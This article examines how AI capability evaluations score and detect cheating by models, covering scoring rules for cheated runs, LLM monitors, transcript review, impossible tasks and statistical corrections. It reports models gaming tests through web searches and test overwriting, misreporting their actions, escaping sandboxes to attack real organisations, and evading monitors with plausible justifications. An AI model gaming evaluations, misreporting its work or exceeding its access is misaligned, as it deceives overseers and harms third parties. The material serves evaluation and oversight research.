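The 11.3-hour estimate comes from METR's usual method and has the narrowest interval. It would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That may be about right, but a more able model would get the same score if it had cheated on long tasks that it could have done honestly. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so much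 of the interval from 5 to 40 hours is doubtful. METR relied on other evidence to judge the model against OpenAI's risk threshold.

METR also disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR understood this approval as a check for confidential material and says it changed no conclusions or tone as a result. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The three estimates are unflattering to OpenAI, which is some reassurance that the review did not shape them.

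METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks should reduce how much METR has to extrapolate, but it still has to choose how to count a cheated run.

### When counting cheating as failure understates ability

GPT-5.6 Sol has no score known to be free of cheating against which to compare the three estimates. The Dreadnode study comes closer to providing such a baseline, because each model tried the same 23 hacking challenges with and without instructions not to cheat.

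With no instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 passed eight challenges cleanly, passed 11 with cheating, and failed four with cheating. It had no clean failures. Counting every cheated run as a failure gives 8/23, or 35%. Counting all passes, as the program did, gives 19/23, or 83%. Discarding the cheated runs leaves only the eight clean passes, which gives 8/8, or 100%.

When told not to cheat, the model passed 20 challenges without cheating under the standard instruction and 14 under the severe one. It had scored eight under the rule that counts cheating as failure.

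The table shows the results of applying each of the three rules to the runs with no instruction. It compares them with the clean passes under each instruction. The percentages are calculated from Kouremetis's counts.

| Model | Cheating as failure | Cheating as success | Cheating discarded | Clean passes, standard instruction | Clean passes, severe instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 83% | 100% | 87% | 61% |
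| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 43% | 20% | 39% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 39% | 30% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 83% | 83% | 74% | 70% |

For all four models, counting cheated runs as failures gives a lower score than the model achieved under either instruction. Discarding those runs gives a score that is too high for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but too low for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, so no standard correction would fix it. The score is too low when a model cheated on challenges it could have solved without cheating.

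The raw score, which counts cheated passes as successes, comes within two challenges of the standard-instruction result for all four models in the table. It comes this close because the models cheated on many challenges that they could also solve honestly. Evaluators still can't ignore cheating, because the raw score also credits the models with every cheated pass on the three challenges that they almost never solved honestly.

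Chance accounts for some of these differences. Kouremetis estimated how much by looking at challenges on which a model had not cheated under either of two prompts. The result changed between pass and failure 18.9% of the time, so two sets of 23 runs by the same model can differ by about four passes through luck alone. Claude Opus 4.8's gains of 12 and six clean passes are larger than that. Its drop from 20 to 14 under the severe instruction is also larger, though not by much, and the study doesn't explain it.

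Claude Opus 4.8 is also an extreme case, because with no instruction it tried to cheat on more challenges than any of the other 21 models. Claude Opus 4.6 shows no clear understatement. It had 15 clean passes with no instruction, 12 with the standard instruction and 17 with the severe one.

Counting a cheated run as a failure can make a model look less capable than it is. That is the cautious error for a company advertising a coding model, but not in a test of dangerous capabilities. If a model took a shortcut but could have broken into the target without cheating, recording a failure makes it look safer than it is.

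### Is the shortcut itself a dangerous skill?

Some people would say that certain shortcuts deserve credit. A hacking evaluation is meant to measure what damage a model could do, and criminals don't follow scope rules. A model that breaks into the machine hosting the test has beaten a real system, not a puzzle with a known solution. GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits against METR's hidden tests were themselves hacking. Marking such a run as a failure treats it the same as a run in which the model achieved nothing.

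Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) support part of this argument in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They point out that an agent can demonstrate a dangerous capability in a run it fails, and that recording only a pass or failure hides this.

The strength of this argument depends on which shortcut the model took. In the Dreadnode runs with no instruction, nearly all the cheating involved web searches, which mostly show that models can use a search engine. Searching also helps in real attacks, since published exploits exist for many known flaws. But a competition write-up solves the exact challenge the model was given, and an attacker will rarely find a similar guide to a particular company's network.

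An attack on the test's own systems is more serious, but it is still evidence of a different ability from the one the task is meant to measure. If a model steals the flag for a code-breaking task from the host machine, evaluators learn about its ability to attack that machine, not its ability to break codes. Recording a pass would therefore be inaccurate, even if the attack took skill.

The problem is worse for time horizons. If a model uses an exploit to pass a 20-hour task, counting the run as a success credits it with work that takes a person 20 hours. Nobody has measured how long a person would need to find and use the exploit, and it might be ten minutes. So the estimate of over 270 hours doesn't measure GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability either.

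Evaluators should therefore report the shortcut separately and say which system the model attacked, how well defended it was and whether the attack worked. Kirgis and colleagues note that the burden of proof depends on the purpose of the analysis, and that a few confirmed incidents may be enough for a safety analysis. One confirmed sandbox escape shows that the model can escape from that sandbox, whereas the accuracy of a pass rate depends on how well all the runs were classified.

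For AISI's accidentally unsolvable task, for example, a score would leave out an incident worth knowing about. The model tried and failed to get into AISI's infrastructure, so a scorer would record a failure whether the evaluators counted cheating as failure or as success. AISI described the incident separately instead of trying to fit it into a score.

### Reporting a range, running the task again or giving one number

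The cheapest honest option is a range. At the bottom, the evaluator assumes that the model would have failed every cheated run, and at the top, that it would have passed every one:

- lowest fair pass rate = clean passes / all runs
- highest fair pass rate = (clean passes + cheated runs) / all runs

The upper limit has to count failed cheated runs as successes, because a model may waste time on a useless shortcut when honest work would have succeeded, so the raw pass rate is not a safe upper limit. Claude Opus 4.8 had 19 passes with no instruction and 20 clean passes under the standard instruction, although a difference of one could easily be luck.

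The width of the range is the number of cheated runs divided by all runs, which is the cheat propensity. AISI's July figures are therefore useful here, even though they were not useful as estimates of inflation. If they include all of the cheating, the fair pass rate on those runs lies within a range 14.1 percentage points wide for GPT-5.4 and 7.8 points wide for Claude Mythos Preview. Many decisions could tolerate that much uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.8 in the Dreadnode study, the range runs from 35% to 100%, which is nearly useless. All of these ranges account only for cheating that the evaluators found, and they don't include sampling error.

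Running the task again with the shortcut removed is slower, but it shows whether the model can pass without cheating. When Dan and colleagues blocked the copying, the model still passed about two thirds of the affected software tasks. Its original score on those tasks would have been zero if cheating counted as failure and 100% if it counted as success. The true figure was probably somewhere in between, and could not have been worked out from the original transcripts.

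To rerun a repaired task fairly, the evaluator has to repeat every run, including the honest ones, and use only the new results. Repeating only the cheated runs inflates the score because it gives the model a second chance on exactly the occasions when it got stuck. Suppose a model can honestly pass a task half the time. In eight runs it passes four and gets stuck in the other four, where it cheats. If the evaluator repeats only those four, the model should pass about two, for a total of six out of eight, or 75%, although its honest pass rate is 50%. The repair can also change the difficulty of the task or leave another shortcut open.

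The other drawback is time. METR says a full evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks, including reviewing suspicious runs. Repeating only the affected tasks would take less time, but models often cheat most on the long tasks, which are the slowest to run. A clear instruction not to cheat is a quicker partial substitute, as the Claude Opus 4.8 results suggest, although some models will cheat anyway.

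A single number is the easiest to use in a graph or ranking, and METR normally publishes one for each model, with an interval. That is reasonable when cheating is too rare for the choice of counting rule to matter much. When the choice does matter, readers would want to know how the evaluator counted cheated runs, which a single number doesn't show. At a minimum, the evaluator should name the rule and publish four counts: clean passes, clean failures, cheated passes and cheated failures. Readers could then apply a different rule or work out the range of scores, which they can do with the Kouremetis figures but not with AISI's July figures.

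With those counts, an evaluator can also tell when a rerun is worthwhile. If a decision depends on whether a model passes more than half of the tasks, a range of 60% to 70% is enough to decide. If the range is 40% to 60%, the evaluator would need to repair and rerun the tasks on which the model cheated.

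## How evaluators look for cheating

A scorer checks only whether the submitted flag is right, so it can't supply those four counts. To separate clean runs from cheated ones, evaluators have to find out how the model reached its answer. Mistakes in sorting the runs affect the results under every counting rule. METR says its result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how it detected cheating.

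Kirgis and colleagues argue that a final score is never enough by itself, because a model can pass a task by copying a fix or fail it because a tool is broken. In τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents, they found faults such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model passed on all five tries from 20.8% to 40.0%.

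Kirgis and colleagues accept in theory that evaluators should simply build better tests, but they doubt, rightly it seems, that anyone can foresee every shortcut in a long task. To people who say that any success should count, they answer that a test is supposed to predict how a model will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the model would still succeed if the setup changed slightly.

A harder objection is that transcripts are long and expensive to read, and the language models that help read them make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a behaviour in a transcript is easier than doing the task, and that reading existing runs costs less than paying for more. Their results only partly support the first point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the 25 faulty τ-Bench tasks but also flagged nine sound ones, and GPT-5 found 23 and flagged 12 sound ones, so a person still had to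 check the flagged tasks.

### Reading transcripts by hand

A human reviewer reads the transcript alongside the task's rules and intended solution, then decides whether the model cheated and explains why. Reviewers can recognise a shortcut that nobody has described before, and they can ask what the task's author meant.

Evaluators can't read every transcript. In the case study in AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, nine models attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts. Most were between 100 and 800 messages long, and many ran to more than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes 40 minutes to read, so 6,390 transcripts of that length would take about 4,260 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

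AISI read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks, then used keyword searches and a language model to estimate how common the problems in the sample were. The sample pointed to a serious fault unrelated to cheating. In at least 30% of its attempts, one model had refused to engage with the task, so its low score was a poor measure of its hacking ability.

CAISI warns in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that small samples work less well for rare behaviour. If 0.3% of runs contain cheating, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 74% chance of seeing none. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest looking where shortcuts are more likely, such as runs that succeeded in very few steps, or hard tasks passed by a model that failed easier ones. Reviewers find more cheating per hour this way, but the rate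 in such a sample is a poor estimate of the overall rate.

Reviewers also disagree. Kirgis and colleagues compared their manual check for faulty tasks in τ-Bench with one by a team at Amazon, and the two agreed on 41 of 50 tasks. Deciding whether a model cheated is a different judgement, but it also depends on working out what the task was meant to require. For judgements like these, Dubois and colleagues recommend several raters who haven't seen the automated results.

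### Searching for known patterns

A pattern matcher is a program that searches transcripts for fixed strings or sequences of actions, such as a competition's name in a web search, and returns every match. It takes little compute, checks every transcript in full, and gives the same results each time.

A simple search captures little context, which causes particular trouble in hacking tests. It matches a command that opens the flag file whether the model runs it in its own sandbox, which is cheating, or sends it to the target machine as part of an attack, which may be the correct solution.

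A keyword search can also miss cases that are worded differently. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals with keywords such as "sorry" and "dangerous", and missed clear refusals that contained neither.

Fixed rules can still be very accurate at catching known shortcuts. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a small simulated job in which a model had to check orders against delivery records. The model could dishonestly raise its score by dropping unfinished orders from its list or by marking them complete without evidence. Two rules caught all 14 runs in which a model tried either shortcut, and wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures. But Kezendirane wrote the rules for those two shortcuts, and they did not cover any others.

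### LLM monitors

LLM monitors like the one used for AISI's July rates usually take the task's rules and the transcript as input, and return a label or a suspicion score. A good monitor also cites the messages that led to its verdict, so a person can check them.

How well a monitor detects cheating depends heavily on what it knows about the task. CAISI found that its reviewer models struggled to tell from a transcript whether the run had passed. They also raised many false alarms on capture-the-flag challenges, where the flag may be hidden almost anywhere. They became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several models, because any single model occasionally makes mistakes.

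A monitor has to distinguish cheating from honest failure, since both can leave a model with a better score than its work deserves. In Kezendirane's study, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, couldn't do this well. With one prompt, it caught 13 of 14 cheating runs but flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With a second prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only four cheating runs. Google's more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given the second prompt, caught nine and raised one false alarm. Fourteen cheating runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference in Llama's false alarms between the two prompts is large.

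The same study includes a shortcut that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. The score was the share of listed orders marked complete, so a model could raise it by adding orders to the list and completing them. Kezendirane scripted 25 new runs using this shortcut. Gemini usually described the action correctly but flagged none of the runs, even though its prompt defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. The smaller model flagged all 25, but its explanations described actions that never happened. So neither a clean verdict nor a correct flag shows that the monitor interpreted the run correctly.

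Long transcripts are also hard to check because language models can overlook details in the middle of a long text. Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting transcripts into smaller pieces. This helps when a single message reveals the cheating, but it can make cheating harder to detect when a rule appears at the start and the model breaks it 200 messages later, because the monitor may see the action without the rule.

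Some of the evidence isn't in the transcript, which may not show, for example, how the host machine assembled the files that the scorer read. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deciding whether an agent had used a shortcut that its task left open. A detector given only transcripts was right 36% of the time, while the paper's own system, which used records from the test infrastructure, was right 96% of the time. The 36% applies to one detector and one rather specific question, so it isn't a general figure for LLM monitors.

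Infrastructure records aren't always enough to identify cheating either. In one run that Zheng and colleagues describe, the agent downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository, converted them to the required format and received full marks. It submitted the final file by the permitted route, so identifying the run as cheating required a judgement about what the agent had downloaded.

### Tasks with no honest solution

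To measure how much a monitor misses, evaluators need runs they already know to be cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the study of impossible tests that NIST describes, produced thousands of them.

Researchers took two sets of programming tasks in which automatic tests check the model's code, and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions imply that a function should return 4 for a given input, the altered test might require 5. In another version, they kept the original test and added the contradictory one. They told the models to follow the instructions, and to stop and report any faulty test. Since a model that obeys will fail the tests, any model that passes must have broken the instructions.

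A language model wrote the alterations, and some of them didn't work. For the larger software tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on both the original correct fix and the unchanged code, and discarded any test that either version passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed test and 3.4% of those with an added one.

They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as monitors. On short, self-contained problems, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating. On the larger tasks, which involve many files, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In some of the missed runs, the monitor accepted the cheating model's plausible but wrong justification for its code. Newer monitors may do better, but these figures show that a monitor can catch most cheating on simple tasks and still miss much of it on complex ones.

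Evaluators can also measure cheating directly by setting impossible tasks. A model can pass these only by cheating, so the pass rate is the cheating rate and nobody has to read transcripts. When one of a task's tests contradicted its instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of larger tasks but only 2.9% of short problems.

The method counts only cheating that works, so it misses failed attempts. It also can't show which passes on the ordinary version of the test came from cheating. And the cheating rate depends heavily on what else the model is allowed to do. When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-5 end the task by asking for human help, its cheating rate on the larger tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%.

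Difficulty also affects cheating differently on impossible tasks. Gui and Kouremetis found more cheating attempts on harder tasks, but Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. A likely reason is that difficulty makes honest work less likely to succeed on an ordinary task, but honest work always fails on an impossible one, so difficulty only makes the shortcut harder to carry out.

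To adapt the method to hacking, an evaluator could repair the weakness that a model is supposed to exploit. The evaluator would then have to be sure that the target had no other weakness within the task's scope, because a model that found one could pass without cheating.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, which can reveal that a model recognised an approach as a shortcut. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a monitor set to wrongly flag 5% of honest runs caught 82% of cheating runs when it could read the reasoning and 44% when it could see only the actions.

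In AISI's tests, evaluators often had no relevant reasoning to read. The institute didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so its results on reasoning cover only the other three models. According to The Decoder, which took its figures from AISI's charts, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. This model decides as it goes how much reasoning to write, if any, so the missing reasoning isn't a sign that it was hiding something. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

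In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged that using a particular control interface might not be allowed, then took a different forbidden action. Cases where a model flags a questionable step and breaks the rules anyway are the easiest for a monitor to catch, so a monitor that relies on them will give a misleading picture of other cheating.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports much more explicit reasoning. In 454 of 467 cheating episodes (97%), both judges found that the agent had recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. In 161 episodes, the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

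The two results don't necessarily conflict. A model that reasons about the task at all can hardly miss a contradiction between a test and its specification, but a model working on a hacking task may cross a boundary in one of hundreds of small steps. AISI also looked for reasoning about the specific cheating action, which is a narrower requirement.

### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the model afterwards whether it did anything suspicious or forbidden. When AISI tried this, the models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

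That figure combines two kinds of answer. Some models may deny searching for the solution when they did, which could mislead an evaluator. If a model instead reports the search but says it was allowed, the evaluator can still decide whether it broke the rules. Questions about specific actions should therefore be more useful than questions about wrongdoing. But the models AISI tested didn't reliably report their actions either, so an evaluator has to check any answer against the transcript.

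Reports that models write without being questioned have a similar weakness. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, many of the agents' reports to the user described the special case in neutral terms, such as "compatibility value", and left out that it broke the specification.

### Dreadnode's four-stage audit

Because the methods miss different things, evaluators usually combine them. Kouremetis describes how Dreadnode did this for its 1,518 transcripts, which contained about 168,000 messages:

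1. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript from beginning to end and compared every tool call with a list of cheating behaviours. It returned a verdict of cheated or clean, with evidence.
2. A pattern matcher searched every transcript for signs such as a competition's name in a web search or a command that opened a flag file. The researchers set it to flag too much rather than too little.
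3. Where the two disagreed, the judge looked again at the action in context. Where they agreed, the pipeline accepted the verdict.
4. A human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements and spot-checked verdicts in which the judge had only medium confidence.

Each run then received one of five labels: solved, cheated pass, cheated failure, honest failure or timeout.

Suppose a model searches its own sandbox for the flag at step 200. The judge misses this, but the pattern matcher flags it, so the judge reviews the step and changes its verdict to cheating. In another run, the model sends the target machine a command that opens the flag file. The pattern matcher flags this too, but the judge classifies it as part of a legitimate attack, and the run is not marked as cheating.

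The later stages exist because the judge alone wasn't good enough. The researchers read several hundred transcripts by hand and found that the judge missed more cheating in those with over 100 messages, which was an ordinary length for the study.

If the judge and the pattern matcher both miss cheating in a run, the pipeline still accepts the run as clean, usually without human review. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to review a sample of unflagged runs. Kouremetis relied on an earlier study for the judge's accuracy instead of testing it independently beforehand, and gives no error rate for the whole pipeline.

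The choice of judge could also matter, because language models sometimes favour output from similar models. Anthropic makes the judge and six of the 22 models. Its models had the highest cheat propensity of any developer's when given no instruction about cheating, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

### Three cheating rates for one benchmark

Auditors have published very different cheating rates for Cybench. NIST reported 0.3% in 2025, based on CAISI's search of its older logs. According to Kouremetis, the Meerkat study, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, found 3.4% in April 2026. Kouremetis's own figure is 37.1%.

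| Published rate | Cases | Counted out of | What counted as a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 4 | all logs | the model solved the task by cheating |
| 3.4% | 16 | 464 passes | the model passed by finding a public write-up or overwriting tests |
| 37.1% | 78 | 210 passes | the model passed and tried to cheat at any point |

Part of the gap arises because CAISI divided by all runs, including failures, while the other two divided by passes. Dividing Dreadnode's 78 cases by all 506 runs gives 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

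Definitions account for some of the remainder. CAISI counted a case only when cheating produced the solution, and its human reviewers confirmed each one. Dreadnode also counted searches that returned nothing. CAISI did see many more attempts than successes. Every model in its analysis of flag guessing had tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, for example, but none had succeeded. (Dreadnode's judge had instructions not to count guesses as cheating, so its definition isn't broader in every respect.)

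The audits also used different models and tools. CAISI found successful lookups only by GPT-5 and o3, and none by older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's models could reach the web only through a command line or Python. Dreadnode tested mostly newer models and gave them a search engine, and most of the cheating it found relied on the web. Both audits included DeepSeek-R1-0528, and neither found that it had solved a Cybench task by cheating.

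Kouremetis also suggests that instructions against cheating may have lowered the rates in other evaluations. This may be true of some, but it doesn't explain CAISI's low figure, because CAISI says its earlier Cybench prompts didn't tell models not to look up flags or walkthroughs. Instructions do narrow the gap within Dreadnode's own study, where cheated passes made up 5.9% of all passes under the severe instruction, not far from Meerkat's 3.4%.

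Kouremetis presents the 37.1% as evidence that earlier audits badly underestimated cheating. Those audits may have missed some, but the new rate comes from newer models with better search tools and a broader definition of cheating, so it doesn't show that the earlier counts were wrong. To find out how much the auditing contributed to the difference, the researchers would have to run each method on the same transcripts.

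## What a clean review can and cannot show

AISI says that, "to the best of our knowledge", no model has cheated in its published results without being caught. Any evaluator that corrects the cheating it finds could truthfully say the same, even if its reviewers were careless, because any case they knew about would already have been caught. The statement's reliability therefore depends on how thoroughly AISI looked for cheating. The Next Web left out the qualification and reported that, according to AISI, no model had yet got past its manual review undetected.

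AISI claims only that it knows of no uncorrected cheating in its results. To conclude that little cheating remains, a reader would have to know what share of it the reviewers catch. Even that would not establish whether the scores are right. Missed cheating doesn't change a score if the shortcut failed or the model would have passed anyway. A score can also be wrong without any cheating, for instance because the model remembered a published solution or refused to attempt the task.

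Near the start of its post, AISI promises to return to what the assurance can and cannot guarantee. The closest it comes is to say, near the end, that it can "often" detect cheating by combining manual review with tools such as its LLM monitor, and that these methods may work less well as models become more capable. "Often" is limited support for an assurance about every published result. AISI doesn't say whether its reviewers read every transcript or a sample, or how much cheating it expects them to miss. None of the later posts in AISI's blog index, which runs to late October, is about the assurance.

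### Correcting a rate for missed cases

An evaluator that knows how often its monitor makes mistakes can estimate how much cheating took place from how much the monitor flagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It uses the monitor's sensitivity, which is the share of cheating runs it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of honest runs it correctly clears. Some of the flags come from real cheating and some are false alarms:

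observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

AISI's monitor flagged about 60 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 475 runs, or 12.6%. If there were no false alarms, the specificity is 1 and the true rate is the observed rate divided by the monitor's sensitivity.

| Assumed sensitivity | Estimated cheating runs, of 475 | Missed runs | Estimated true rate |
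|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67 | 7 | 14.0% |
| 80% | 75 | 15 | 15.8% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 25.3% |

AISI estimated its monitor's false-negative rate, the share of cheating it misses, but didn't include the figure in the post, so readers can't tell which row is closest. All three are plausible, since the monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught between 42% and 89% of cheating, depending on the model and the tasks.

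False alarms inflate the raw figure. If the monitor caught 80% of cheating but also flagged 5% of honest runs, 60 flags would point to only about 48 cheating runs, or 10.2%, and AISI's "lower bound" would be too high. With those error rates, the raw figure overstates cheating whenever the true rate is below 20%.

Monitor errors are the biggest problem when cheating is rare. If 0.3% of runs contain cheating, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of honest runs will raise more than three false alarms for every real case. CAISI had people confirm each case it reported, which removes false alarms but does not find cheating the monitor missed.

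The error rates are estimates too, and often rough ones. If a monitor catches 16 of 20 known examples, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so 60 flags could correspond to anywhere from 65 to 103 cheating runs. In one example from Lee and colleagues, narrowing the interval for the true rate to under 10 percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled cases.

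*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that applying the same correction to every model can bias comparisons between them if the judge is better at assessing some models than others. AISI used one monitor for five models that cheat in different ways. Suppose it caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating but only half of Claude Mythos Preview's. Sol's 60 flags would then mean about 67 cheating runs and Mythos Preview's 37 would mean 74, reversing their order. Nothing in AISI's post suggests a gap that large, but web searches are presumably easier to spot than some ways of getting around a sandbox.

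### When reviewers find nothing

The correction doesn't help when reviewers find no cheating and there are no false alarms, because zero divided by any sensitivity is zero. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If something happens in none of n cases, the upper end of the 95% interval for its true rate is about 3/n.

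If a share p of all runs contains cheating, the chance that n randomly chosen runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the 95% upper limit on the cheating rate after a clean review. If reviewers catch only some of the cheating they read, the limit rises to about 3/(n × sensitivity), where sensitivity is the share they catch.

Suppose a model has 1,000 passes, and reviewers read 150 of them at random and find no cheating. If they catch all cheating in the passes they read, the upper limit on the model's cheating rate is 2%, or about 20 passes. The limit rises to 2.5%, or about 25 passes, if they catch 80% of cheating, and to 4%, or about 40 passes, if they catch half.

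The sample has to be random, and the runs have to be reasonably independent. If the 150 passes are ten tries at each of 15 tasks, and a model that finds a shortcut tends to use it every time, the reviewers have little more evidence than 15 independent runs would give them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, which matters as much here as in a drug trial.

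If AISI's reviewers read every transcript, there is no sampling error, and the only concern is cheating they fail to spot. Even reviewers who catch just half of all cheating would have only about a 6% chance of missing four cheated passes in a row. That is reassuring only if the misses are independent, because reviewers who don't recognise a certain shortcut will miss it every time.

### A few passes on the hardest tasks

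Even if cheating is rare overall, it could undermine a headline result, because that result may rest on very few runs. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

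There is no sign that Claude Mythos Preview cheated in those three runs. But if it had, and the reviewers had missed it, the model would not have been the first to complete the attack, and its success rate would have been zero instead of 30%. The other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, which is not far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

Three runs would be only 0.6% of a 475-run evaluation. So even if an evaluator showed with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs contained missed cheating, the headline result could still be wrong.

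Missed cheating is also more likely in runs like these, because models tend to cheat more on hard tasks. Few runs pass the hardest tasks, so reviewers can read each of those passes in full, more than once, and sample the easier ones. An evaluator that reported reading, for example, the three completed runs of The Last Ones this way would tell readers more than one that reported only that it had reviewed transcripts.

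### Shortcuts that reviewers don't recognise

AISI's estimate of what its monitor misses is based on cheating that people had already found, so it provides little information about unfamiliar kinds of cheating. This is the main weakness of any clean review, and it can't be corrected with a formula.

If a model cheats in 100 runs, using familiar shortcuts in 80 and a new one in 20, a monitor might catch 72 of the familiar cases and none of the new ones. An evaluator who has measured the monitor's sensitivity as 90% on known examples would then estimate that the model cheated in 80 runs in total. The monitor's real sensitivity is 72%, and the estimate misses 20 cases. The 20 runs with the new shortcut could cause most of the error in the published score, because the evaluator will have corrected most of the familiar cases.

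Kezendirane's experiment had a similar result. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed every run that used a shortcut its prompt didn't mention. Even after correcting for the model's sensitivity to the familiar shortcuts, an evaluator starting from zero flags would have concluded that there was no cheating.

Lee and colleagues say that their correction stays unbiased even when the labelled examples differ from the runs under test. That is true if the two sets differ only in how much cheating they contain, because a monitor can have the same sensitivity on both. If they contain different kinds of cheating, the sensitivity changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* finds that the correction can then amplify the error, especially when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. For a monitor with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, this value is 0.5, so an error of one percentage point in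 the specificity moves the estimated cheating rate by up to two points.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a list of known cheating risks for each benchmark, plus an "other" category to allow for unexpected kinds. Three models review each transcript and give any cheating they find a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. Under a rule like that, if one reviewer noticed something strange and scored it 8 but the other two scored it 2, the average would be 4 and the case would go unreported. Someone looking for new kinds of cheating should read those cases. CAISI did use disagreements between reviewers to improve its rules.

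CAISI also found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewers, for example by asking them to flag any successful solution that differed from the intended one. A reviewer can do this without knowing what the shortcut looks like. Many of the flagged runs will be honest solutions that the task's author didn't think of, so a person has to sort them. The approach probably works best on short puzzles with one documented answer, because almost every success in a 32-step network attack will differ somewhere from the reference solution.

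### Anthropic's repeated search

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its old test transcripts for unauthorised access, not for passes earned by cheating. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that, in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic grouped these runs into three incidents. Because the search wasn't for cheating, its figures can't be used to estimate how much cheating evaluators miss, but they do show how a very large search can miss cases.

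In its September assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems during a run in January. Anthropic had initially missed it because it wanted to publish quickly and relied on an AI agent to search for incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

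The first search found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%, and the true share would be lower if others remain undiscovered. It missed the fourth because that incident was outside the collection the reviewers searched. A statistical limit calculated from the 141,006 runs in that collection would not have revealed this gap, because it applies only to those runs.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the four again is a useful test of the method, but it is another test on known examples. The first stage would have missed any incident that left none of the signs it looked for.

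When Anthropic looked again, it also changed its interpretation of the runs it had already found. In July it said Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because Claude believed they were part of a simulation. By September Anthropic thought Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims based on what the model wrote.

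The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Anthropic tested the monitor on the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software repository. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

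In *Terminal Wrench*, by contrast, a monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the model's reasoning. The two results are compatible, since reasoning often exposes a shortcut but can also contain a plausible excuse for one. Evaluators could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and have a person read the transcripts where the verdicts differ.

### Testing a clean result

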